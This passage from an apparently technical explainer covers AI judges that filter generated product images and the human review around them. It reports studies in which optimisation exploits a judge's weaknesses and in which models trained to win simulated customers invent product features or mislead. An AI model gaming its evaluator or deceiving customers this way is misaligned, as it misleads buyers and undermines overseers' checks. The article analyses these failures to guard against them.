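| Same instruction again, judge keeps the better image | 55.0% |
| Instruction rewritten without naming the faults | 56.6% |
| Instruction rewritten to correct the named faults | 65.7% |

In the last method, the system also fixed its list of requirements before the first attempt, so that a rewrite couldn't drop a requirement that was hard to meet. Without this rule, the result fell to 57.8%.

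How much the comments help depends on the judge that writes them. On another benchmark, the generator alone met 22.4% of requests. The complete system met 24.2% with Qwen3.6-Plus as its judge and 48.2% with a smaller model that Han and colleagues had trained as a judge.

Their requests have fairly definite requirements, whereas *Visual Persuasion* tests what happens when the goal is simply to be chosen. The study used 100 images for each of four tasks: buying a product, buying a house, booking a hotel and hiring a job candidate. An image editor first made each image more appealing in a single step, with instructions not to change the product, building or person. The study then used three search methods to try to improve on this edit.

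The method that did best with most of the models, Competitive Visual Prompt Optimization (CVPO), works as follows:

1. It keeps two competing versions of the image.
2. A VLM compares them under three different judge prompts. It sees each pair in both orders, and a vote counts only if the same image wins both times.
3. A language model reads the reasons for the votes and writes several new editing instructions for the losing version.
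4. The resulting images compete to replace the loser.
5. The search stops when the votes are nearly even, or after 30 rounds. It took 17 on average.

Gemini 3 Flash was the judge throughout the search. Afterwards, nine models from five companies compared the original image, the first edit and the final version in pairs, choosing one image from each pair. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers set inconsistent answers aside. If the edits made no difference, each version would win 50% of its comparisons. The table shows the results for CVPO.

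| Who chose | Original | First edit | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, all tasks | 22–33% | 53–57% | 67–73% |
| People, all tasks | 29% | 59% | 66% |
| People, products only | 38% | 52% | 60% |

### Whether the edits also persuade people

The study included 154 people in three experiments. The 64 people in the first experiment made the choices in the table. They too preferred the edited images, though less strongly for products than for the other tasks. Most of the improvement came from the first edit, which used no feedback from a judge.

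The benefit of further search is less clear. People's preference for the final version over the first edit narrowly missed statistical significance with CVPO, but was significant with another method that tests one new version at a time against the current best.

Models and people differed most when comparing the three methods' final images with one another. The nine models chose CVPO's images in 54% to 77% of their comparisons, but chose VisualTextGrad's in only 13% to 31%. VisualTextGrad never compares two versions during its search. Fifty people chose CVPO's images 52% of the time and VisualTextGrad's 51%. The sample was too small to reveal a slight preference, but a gap as wide as the models' would have been obvious. CVPO's more competitive search had therefore found features that strongly influenced the models' choices but had almost no effect on people's.

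These choices between two images don't measure a false-accept rate, but an edit that makes a photograph more attractive probably makes a filter more likely to accept it, even if the product has a fault. If edits triple the odds of acceptance for every photograph in the running example without correcting any faults, sensitivity rises from 90% to 96% and the false-accept rate rises from 20% to 43%, so the precision of the kept set falls from 66% to 49%.

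The edits can also introduce faults. To check that the edits preserved identity, the researchers asked people to match original images with their CVPO versions, in sets of ten. Both people who saw a pair matched it incorrectly in only 11 of 400 cases. Ten of these showed job candidates, and the other showed a frying pan that closely resembled another pan in the set.

This test is too coarse for a shop, because someone could easily match a chipped mug with a picture that leaves out the chip. The researchers' summary of the edits includes changes to products' materials, added logos, and wallets opened to show cash and bank cards. The edits also added fireplaces and skyline views to hotels, added swimming pools to houses, and removed power lines near houses. This is another reason to check accuracy separately, against a picture of the real product.

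A cap on attempts limits the search for one item, but it doesn't stop the program from learning from earlier ones. The researchers condensed the recurring edits into one instruction per task and applied it once to each new image. On three of the four tasks, the resulting images won significantly more often than those produced by a plain request for a more appealing image. The exception was products, probably because one instruction can't suit items as different as a backpack and a bed.

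The researchers also tried to undo the effect by having a model edit both images to remove differences in background, lighting and props before the choice. Three passes reduced the models' preference for the optimised images but didn't eliminate it. People in the first experiment chose the optimised product image over the original 66% of the time, while a separate group of 40 people chose it 50% of the time after three passes. This remedy is risky for a filter because an editor that removes distracting differences can also remove a defect, such as a chip.

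### Keeping one judge out of the search

A *held-out judge* is a model whose decisions never influence the retries, edits, prompts or training. The shop can use one to monitor the search. If the simulated customer's acceptance rate rises from 41% to 90% while the held-out judge's barely changes, the search has probably exploited a weakness in the simulated customer rather than improved the photographs.

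Even when a separate model acts as critic, its scores aren't independent evidence of quality if the system uses them to choose what to keep. In *SceneSmith*, one model designs the room, another criticises it, and the system can undo changes that lower the critic's scores. This reduces the risk that a model approves its own mistakes, but the system still favours rooms that the critic scores highly. The independent evidence comes from 205 people, who found the system's rooms more realistic than other systems' in 92% of comparisons.

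A held-out judge can also be wrong because models share preferences. In *Visual Persuasion*, only Gemini 3 Flash guided the search, and it chose CVPO's final version 46 percentage points more often than the original. For the eight models not used in the search, the difference was 35 to 51 points. Part of that agreement is justified, because people liked the edited images too. But most of these models also strongly preferred CVPO's images to VisualTextGrad's, and people didn't share that strong preference. A held-out judge would have confirmed an improvement that people couldn't see, so the shop also needs people to label a sample of the final photographs.

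A judge can also influence the search indirectly. Han and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts on a separate set of 530 requests to write a library of advice, which their system consults for new requests. They never used its verdict on a request to improve the image for that same request. The system met 65.7% of the test requests with the library and 55.7% without it. The advice may well produce better images, but some of it may only teach the system what Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts. The same problem arises when a developer tries ten prompts and keeps the one that the held-out judge scores highest.

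### Training a model to win simulated customers

Training changes the generator itself, so its later output contains whatever wins approval, with no need to search for it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether models that learn to win simulated customers also become more deceptive. They told two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write persuasive sales pitches that stayed true to the product description.

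The model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 electronics products from Amazon. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 customers, each with a short biography (one was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*). Each customer commented on the pitches and chose one. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the researchers trained the model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In *text feedback*, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments.

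El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 other products. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times for misrepresentation, and the table gives the averages.

| Model and training | Comparisons won against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
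| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is the relative increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Three GPT-4o checks of the untrained model gave rates of 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54%, so a difference this small could come from the check itself. Qwen's misleading pitches increased more, but the model won hardly any more customers.

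Other results in the paper are stronger. El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Llama with text feedback won 57% of comparisons, and the share of its pitches that were misleading rose from 2.4% to 3.6%. This share was higher in every check of the trained model than in any check of the untrained one. In a similar experiment with social media posts, the share of posts containing invented figures rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for Llama. Training for approval can therefore make a model less truthful, but it doesn't always.

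Real people also preferred the pitches Llama wrote after training with text feedback. Thirty-eight participants compared these with its pitches from before training, and chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This is almost exactly the trained model's success rate with simulated customers. However, the test covered only 49 products and each person judged about half of them, so the choices weren't independent.

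The participants saw only the pitches. In one of El and Zou's examples, the trained model invented a silicone case for a watch, and someone reading only the pitch can't know that the product description never mentions silicone. Unless human annotators also see the product's real details, they would reward this invention just as simulated customers do.

Related experiments mostly found effects in the same direction, but the size varies. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of bargaining between language models, found that agents trained only for their own gain became better at bargaining and less honest, whether they were buying or selling. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), training one model to favour the business raised its deception rate only from 21% to 23–25%. The paper calls this "directional evidence", not a confirmed replication.

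Competition can lead language models to make false claims even without training. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write product listings under competitive pressure. Although told to be honest, the models invented features in 63% to 80% of listings. This rate is far higher than El and Zou's, partly because the models saw only some of each product's features and the researchers counted any added feature the product lacked.

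Yang and colleagues also simulated a remedy in which customer complaints lowered a seller's rating, which reduced its sales. A note then prompted the model to reconsider what it had done. The models invented much less when lying had these consequences than when it had none. A shop could similarly link returns and complaints to the photograph each buyer saw, and stop training on photographs that lead to too many.

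### When training on filtered data still helps

Feng and colleagues worked out how good a filter has to be for training on generated data to succeed. Their theory concerns labels rather than pictures. A generator assigns each example to one of two classes and is wrong with probability p. The filter keeps correctly labeled examples with probability φ, which corresponds to the shop's sensitivity, and wrongly labeled ones with probability ψ, which corresponds to its false-accept rate. A simple classifier then trains on the examples the filter keeps.

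With unlimited data, the classifier learns the true classes perfectly if p is below a *breakdown point*:

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Above this breakdown point, it learns the exact opposite. The breakdown point is an error rate of 0.5 without a filter and 1 with a perfect filter. For the shop's filter, it is 1 / (1 + 0.20/0.90), or about 0.82. A generator that is wrong 70% of the time is therefore good enough, but one that is wrong 98% of the time, as with the glass teapot, is not.

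The condition is met when more than half of the kept labels are right. In this model, wrong labels cancel correct ones, so the classifier learns what most of the labels indicate. But an image generator trained on 270 good photographs and 140 bad ones can learn to make both kinds, because the good ones don't cancel the bad ones.

Experiments with limited data support the idea that an imperfect filter can help. Feng and colleagues used their eigenvalue model to generate 10 million answers, 50 times the size of its original training set. A new model trained on all of them did worse than the generator, but with a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. Filters that kept every correct answer helped only if they let through no more than about half of the wrong ones.

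In a simulation with a weak filter, training on about 10,000 kept examples worked better than training on more. One likely reason is that extra data averages out random mistakes but reinforces systematic ones.

A stronger model isn't necessarily a better filter. When Llama-2 wrote news summaries for training, selecting them with the stronger Llama-3 worked no better than choosing at random, while selecting them with Llama-2 itself improved on the original generator. Each model kept the summaries that were most predictable to it, which is a different task from answering a prompt as a judge. The breakdown point that Feng and colleagues estimated for each filter predicted which would work better. The shop can measure φ and ψ on its own generator's output before paying for training.

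### Repeated rounds

That theory covers one round of filtering and training. A shop might repeat the cycle, using each new generator to make the next batch. In the simplest case, each generator reproduces the mix of photographs in its training set exactly. The share of any kind of photograph after t rounds is then proportional to:

original share × (probability that the filter accepts that kind)ᵗ

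Human judgement doesn't appear in this expression. Whatever the filter accepts most often gradually takes over, whether or not people think it is good.

Suppose the simulated customer's mistakes are systematic. It rejects all 560 bad photographs with a visible fault and accepts all 140 with a fault it can't detect. As in the earlier example of lost variety, it accepts 97.5% of the good conventional photographs and 60% of the good unusual ones.

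| Rounds of training | Good, conventional | Good, unusual | Bad, fault detected | Bad, fault missed | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 6% | 56% | 14% | 41% |
| 1 | 57% | 9% | 0% | 34% | 95% |
| 5 | 59% | 1% | 0% | 39% | 98% |
| 10 | 57% | 0.1% | 0% | 43% | 99% |

The first round raises the share of good photographs from 30% to 66%. Every later round makes the output slightly worse and less varied, while the acceptance rate continues to rise. Real generators don't copy their training data exactly, so the speed and extent of the change would differ. The same problem occurred at JD.com, where a generator learned to paint plain, repetitive backgrounds that passed inspection.

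Adding human-approved photographs to each training set would slow the change, because those photographs don't depend on the filter's decisions. The shop also needs new human labels after every round, since the old error rates no longer apply. In this example, the false-accept rate rises from 20% to 100% after one round of training, because the only bad photographs left have faults the filter can't detect. Putting the new acceptance rate of 95% into the Rogan–Gladen formula with the old error rates would give an impossible base rate of 107%.

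A random sample of 200 photographs per round has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. This is precise enough to show that a third are bad, but not to detect a decline of one point per round. The loss of variety would be easier to see, because the number of good unusual photographs in the sample would fall from about 18 after the first round to about 3 after the fifth.

The shop can use some of these labels to correct the simulated customer, for example by training it to recognise the missed fault. It has to keep the rest to measure the corrected filter, which will have different error rates and may have new blind spots.

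## Sharing the work between the simulated customer and human reviewers

If the simulated customer decides about every photograph, the shop needs no reviewers but publishes 140 bad photographs. If people decide about every photograph, they have to look at all 1,000. The shop can also divide the work in four ways:

- People check only the photographs that the simulated customer accepts.
- The simulated customer decides the clear cases and escalates the rest. *Escalation* means sending an item to a human reviewer instead of letting the filter decide.
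- The simulated customer points out possible faults, and people decide about every photograph.
- The simulated customer decides about every photograph, and people audit a random sample of its decisions.

The table assumes that reviewers always match the human reference label. The escalation row uses invented figures from an example further on.

| Arrangement | Photographs people review | Bad photographs published | Good photographs lost |
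|---|---|---|---|
| People review everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| People check what the model accepts | 410 | 0 | 30 |
| Model escalates unclear cases | 600 | 18 | 6 |
| Model points out faults, people decide | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| People only audit | A sample | Up to 140 | Up to 30 |
| Full replacement | 0 | 140 | 30 |

### People check what the model accepts

Reviewing the 410 accepted photographs instead of all 1,000 cuts the human work by 59%. Accurate reviewers remove all 140 false accepts, but they never see the 30 good photographs that the simulated customer rejected. The shop therefore gets 270 good photographs instead of 300, and the work per good photograph falls by slightly less, from 3.3 reviews to 1.5:

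saving in reviews per good photograph = 1 − base rate / precision = 1 − 0.30 / 0.659 ≈ 54%

The shop also has to pay for generation and filtering. Giro-i-Nieto and colleagues at Amazon include these in a cost model, which in the notation used here is:

cost per good image = (generation + filtering) / πs + review / precision

πs is the share of generated images that are good and pass the filter. The paper applied the model to product pictures with backgrounds made by the image generator SDXL, 18.7% of which were good. (The paper's introduction gives 1.87%, apparently a misplaced decimal point, since the test set and the cost calculation use 18.7%.) The best filter accepted 11.8% of the images, and 40% of those were good. The cost per good image fell from $2.69 to $1.30, a 52% saving.

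In the supplement, Giro-i-Nieto and colleagues repeat the calculation for a newer generator, Flux. Without a filter, 50.8% of its images were good. The filter raised this share to 69.4% and saved 26% of the work. A filter saves less work when the generator is better.

In both cases, the best filter was a classifier trained on annotators' labels, not a VLM. With SDXL, a series of classifiers that each checked for one type of fault saved 36%. Replacing one of these classifiers with a VLM reduced the saving to 20%.

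The best SDXL filter discarded roughly three-quarters of the good images, so Amazon would have to generate about 21 images for each good one it kept, compared with about 5 without the filter. The extra images add little to the total cost, because generating an image costs about a fifth of a cent and reviewing it costs 50 cents. The review price assumes that three annotators each answer 13 questions about the image. If a review cost one cent, the filter would raise the cost per good image from about 6.5 to 6.9 cents.

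The savings are also uncertain for difficult images. The calculation uses only the 46% of images on which all three annotators agreed about whether there was any defect. It also treats the reviewers' decisions as correct. In the running example, reviewers who missed a tenth of the 140 bad photographs would let 14 through. They could easily miss more, because the simulated customer overlooked the faults in these photographs, and people may find them hard to see too.

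### The model decides the clear cases

The shop could save work on rejections as well as acceptances if it knew which of the simulated customer's decisions to trust. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, describe a way to choose these decisions and limit how often they contradict people. They tested it on comparisons of two texts. Applied to the shop's photographs, it would work as follows:

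1. The shop estimates the simulated customer's confidence. It shows the model five photographs with one annotator's decisions and asks it to predict that annotator's decision on a new photograph. It repeats this for five annotators and averages the probabilities. If the predicted probabilities of acceptance are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the model accepts the photograph with a confidence of 0.80.
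2. People label a random 500 photographs, and the model judges the same ones. These photographs are the *calibration set*.
3. The shop sets a target. Here, the model may contradict people on at most 10% of the photographs it decides itself. The shop also accepts a 10% risk that an unlucky calibration set leads it to miss this target.
4. The shop tests confidence thresholds, starting with the strictest. Suppose 200 photographs have a confidence of at least 0.95, and the model contradicts people on 12 of them, or 6%. The true rate could be higher, so the shop calculates an upper bound, which is the highest true rate that would produce 12 or fewer contradictions at least 10% of the time. The bound is 8.8%, so this threshold passes.
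5. The shop lowers the threshold until the bound exceeds the target. At 0.90, suppose the model decides 260 photographs and contradicts people on 20. That is only 7.7%, but the bound is 10.3%, so the shop keeps the threshold at 0.95.
6. The model decides new photographs if its confidence is at least 0.95, which is about 40% of them. People decide the other 60%.

Jung and colleagues send an uncertain item to a stronger model with its own threshold before a person takes over. The system abstains only if none of the models is confident enough.

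In a test on chatbot answers, the target was 85% agreement with people. GPT-4 agreed with people 78% of the time when it decided every comparison. The combined system decided 63% of the comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. With a threshold chosen from the observed error rate, without an upper bound, GPT-4 met the target only 54% of the time.

The confidence estimate determines how much work the method saves. On one benchmark, GPT-4's stated confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.55, barely above chance. Estimating confidence by predicting individual annotators' judgments raised the AUC to 0.72.

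People also agreed with one another less often on the comparisons the system left undecided (82%, compared with 90% on the others). The shop's reviewers would therefore receive the photographs that people agree on least, and one reviewer may not be enough to settle them.

The guarantee covers all the model's own decisions together, so it doesn't directly limit the share of bad photographs among those it accepts. Suppose the 200 confident decisions consist of 60 acceptances, 9 of them wrong, and 140 rejections, 3 of them wrong. The overall error rate is 6%, but 15% of the photographs published without review are bad. To limit that share, the shop should set the threshold using acceptances alone. With only 60 acceptances, a threshold would pass the 10% target only if no more than two were wrong, so the shop would probably need a larger calibration set.

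Several papers from 2026 extend this approach. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) has a model compare two answers in both orders and averages the probabilities, so that a preference for one position lowers the model's confidence. With a target error rate of 10%, the average error rate stayed just below 10%. The models decided 25% to 98% of the comparisons, depending on the model and benchmark. *SCOPE*'s guarantee on the error rate holds on average over calibration sets, whereas Jung and colleagues limit the risk that any one calibration set produces a bad threshold.

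The same researchers' *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) covers true-or-false verdicts on single answers, which are closer to accepting or rejecting a photograph. If the model is uncertain about an answer, it judges again using web search results, and a person reviews only the answers that remain uncertain. The shop could similarly have the model judge an uncertain photograph again alongside a picture of the real product. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) covers choices among several answers. The model first produces a shortlist that very probably contains the answer people prefer, then picks one only if the choice passes a reliability test. This method would suit a shop choosing among several photographs of the same product.

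The decision to escalate should depend on the photograph's content as well as the simulated customer's confidence. *ImagenWorld* (2026) found that a VLM agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another on whether an image fitted its instructions. But the VLM was too lenient about unreadable text, misaligned layouts and similar defects. The shop could therefore send every photograph with writing on the packaging to a reviewer, even when the simulated customer is confident.

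### Four votes instead of a confidence score

Disagreement between repeated judgments is a simpler sign that an item needs a person. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RuleSafe-VL*, used this sign when labeling 2,166 image-text pairs for a content moderation test. They queried GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 twice each and sent any case where the four votes split to experts. The experts also audited 300 randomly chosen unanimous cases to check for mistakes both models shared.

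Experts reviewed 1,161 cases with split votes, roughly half of all cases. They confirmed the provisional label in 651, revised it in 440 (38%) and removed 86 they couldn't settle. (These add up to 1,177, slightly more than the published total.) The models' disagreement led experts to many labels that needed correction. To know how well the votes sort easy cases from hard ones, a developer would also need the revision rate among unanimous cases. If experts would have revised 38% of those too, the votes would be no better than random selection.

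At the price Giro-i-Nieto and colleagues give for a call to Amazon's VLM, four votes on each of the shop's 1,000 photographs would cost $1.64, about as much as three of their human reviews. But the models can make the same mistakes, and the method doesn't put an upper bound on errors unless the shop calibrates it on labelled photographs.

### When the calibration stops applying

The guarantees depend on new items resembling the calibration set, as if both had been drawn at random from the same stream. A new generator can break this assumption. Suppose the old one drew chipped mugs with obvious chips, and the new one smooths the chips over. The simulated customer may accept these false pictures with high confidence, so they never reach a reviewer. The 10% limit then no longer holds, even though the threshold is the same.

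A judge's error rates vary with the way a generator makes its images. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares improving a generator's output by training it with rewards and by having a VLM pick the best of 16 images. Three VLM judges all accepted far more of the wrong images when a VLM had picked them. On text, Fiedler found that one judge's Youden's J was 0.53 on Qwen's biology answers but only 0.18 on Gemma's.

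A threshold sometimes still works on data that differs from the data used to set it. Jung and colleagues set thresholds on answers from some chatbots and tested them on answers from others. The system still met its target in more than 90% of trials, though it decided somewhat fewer comparisons. The difference was fairly mild, because all the answers came from the same collection of chatbot conversations.

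Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested larger changes, such as new topics and new answer options, with small language models that choose among fixed options. With a target error rate of 10%, their method exceeded the target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, a little above the 10% risk of failure they had allowed. A simpler confidence score exceeded the target in 5 to 15 tests. They state that no guarantee is possible for changes the calibration didn't cover.

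Comparing accuracy on two tasks can't replace calibrating again. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, transferred corrections of language-model judges' confidence from one kind of task to another 1,176 times. The difference in accuracy between the two tasks correlated only weakly with how badly the correction failed (0.25, with an interval that included zero, and 0.09 for a second generator).

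The shop can at least watch for changes without new labels. Saeed and colleagues compared the mix of answers in the latest 50 decisions with the usual mix. This detected 95% to 99% of the changes in how common each correct answer was, while methods based on confidence or on the input text missed them. The shop could similarly watch for a sudden change in the acceptance rate, which would show that something had changed, but not whether the photographs had become better or merely more deceptive.

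### The model points out faults, and people decide

Reviewers overlook faults too, so a model can be useful even if people still check everything. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, tested this at Anoki, a company that generates 15-second video advertisements for products in online shops. Several AI models list possible faults in the scenes, narration and captions. Reviewers accept or reject each finding and add faults that the models missed. To check the product itself, a VLM compares each scene with the catalogue photographs.

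Before any of these judges existed, people labelled 120 scenes, 29 of which showed the product incorrectly. The VLM flagged 56 scenes, including 26 of those 29. If it had decided alone, it would also have discarded 30 of the 91 good scenes. A stricter standard would make 71% of the flags correct but catch only 15 of the 29 faulty scenes. Agarwaal and colleagues preferred more false alarms, because a reviewer can reject one with a click, while a missed fault can reach customers.

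Seeing the VLM's findings strongly affected what reviewers reported. In 58% of the scenes from 60 advertisements, a majority of the reviewers who saw the findings marked the product as wrong. Two reviewers who checked the same advertisements without the findings marked it as wrong in 26% of scenes on average. One of these two had reviewed the advertisements with the findings two weeks earlier. That reviewer marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes with the findings and 19% without them.

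The VLM's findings may have helped reviewers notice real faults, or reviewers may have accepted its false alarms. The VLM flagged 70% of the scenes in the full set of 120 advertisements. If its error rates there were the same as on the labelled scenes, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an estimate of about 65% of scenes with a faulty product. Reviewers who saw the findings marked 60%, so most of their marks could be right. But if the VLM raised more false alarms on these advertisements than on the labelled scenes, reviewers may have followed it too readily. Nobody labelled the full set before the reviewers saw the findings, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

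The arrangement may improve detection, but it doesn't save time. The median review took 4.1 minutes with the findings and 2.9 without. The extra time doesn't seem to explain the difference in marks, because reviewers who took at least 4.1 minutes without the findings still marked only 35% of scenes. The findings may also help people stay attentive. Without them, one reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 advertisements but only 12% in the last 20, and the median review time fell from 4.4 to 1.5 minutes. With the findings, the same reviewer's marks showed no such decline.

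Human reviewers must also check cases where the model finds no fault. Reviewers reported a problem with the script in 88 reviews, and the model had found no fault in 60 of those. If Anoki had skipped the script question whenever the model found no fault, reviewers would not have been asked about the script in those 60 reviews.

### People only audit

An audit saves the most work when there are many photographs. Labelling 200 accepted and 200 rejected photographs takes almost as much work as reviewing all 410 acceptances in the running example, so a shop with 1,000 photographs should review the acceptances instead. With 100,000 photographs, the same audit would replace 41,000 reviews.

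But the audit only measures the errors, so the shop would still publish about 14,000 bad photographs, except for the few that reviewers found. An audit alone therefore works better for training data that can tolerate some bad items than for photographs that customers rely on.

### A procedure for a team

A team that wants to use a simulated customer can choose among these arrangements as follows:

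1. State whose acceptance the filter should reproduce, such as an inspector's or a customer's. This determines who labels the photographs and what information they need.
2. Have people label a random sample from before filtering, without seeing the model's decisions or findings. At Anoki, reviewers who saw the findings marked the product wrong in more than twice as many scenes as those who didn't.
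3. Set a maximum false-accept rate before looking at the results. Suppose the shop will tolerate 10% bad photographs among those it publishes. With a base rate of 30% and a sensitivity of 90%, the false-accept rate can be at most about 4%. If the sample contains 210 bad photographs, the filter may accept no more than 3 of them to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 4%. The running example's filter would accept about 42, so people would have to check what it accepts. The shop should set a minimum sensitivity at the same time, since a filter that rejects everything has no false accepts.
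4. Calculate both rates for each type of product and each style of photograph. If the filter works for mugs but not for glass teapots, people can review the teapots while the filter handles the mugs. Each type needs enough labels of its own.
5. Audit random rejects during normal use, even if people check every acceptance. Otherwise nobody will notice if the filter starts to discard good photographs of one kind, as Amazon's VLM did at first with rich backgrounds.
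6. Repeat the check with fresh labels whenever the generator, the judge or the prompt changes. A company that offers a VLM over the internet may update it, so the shop should use a fixed version where it can. Between checks, a jump in the acceptance rate or a growing disagreement with a held-out judge is a reason to label a new sample early.
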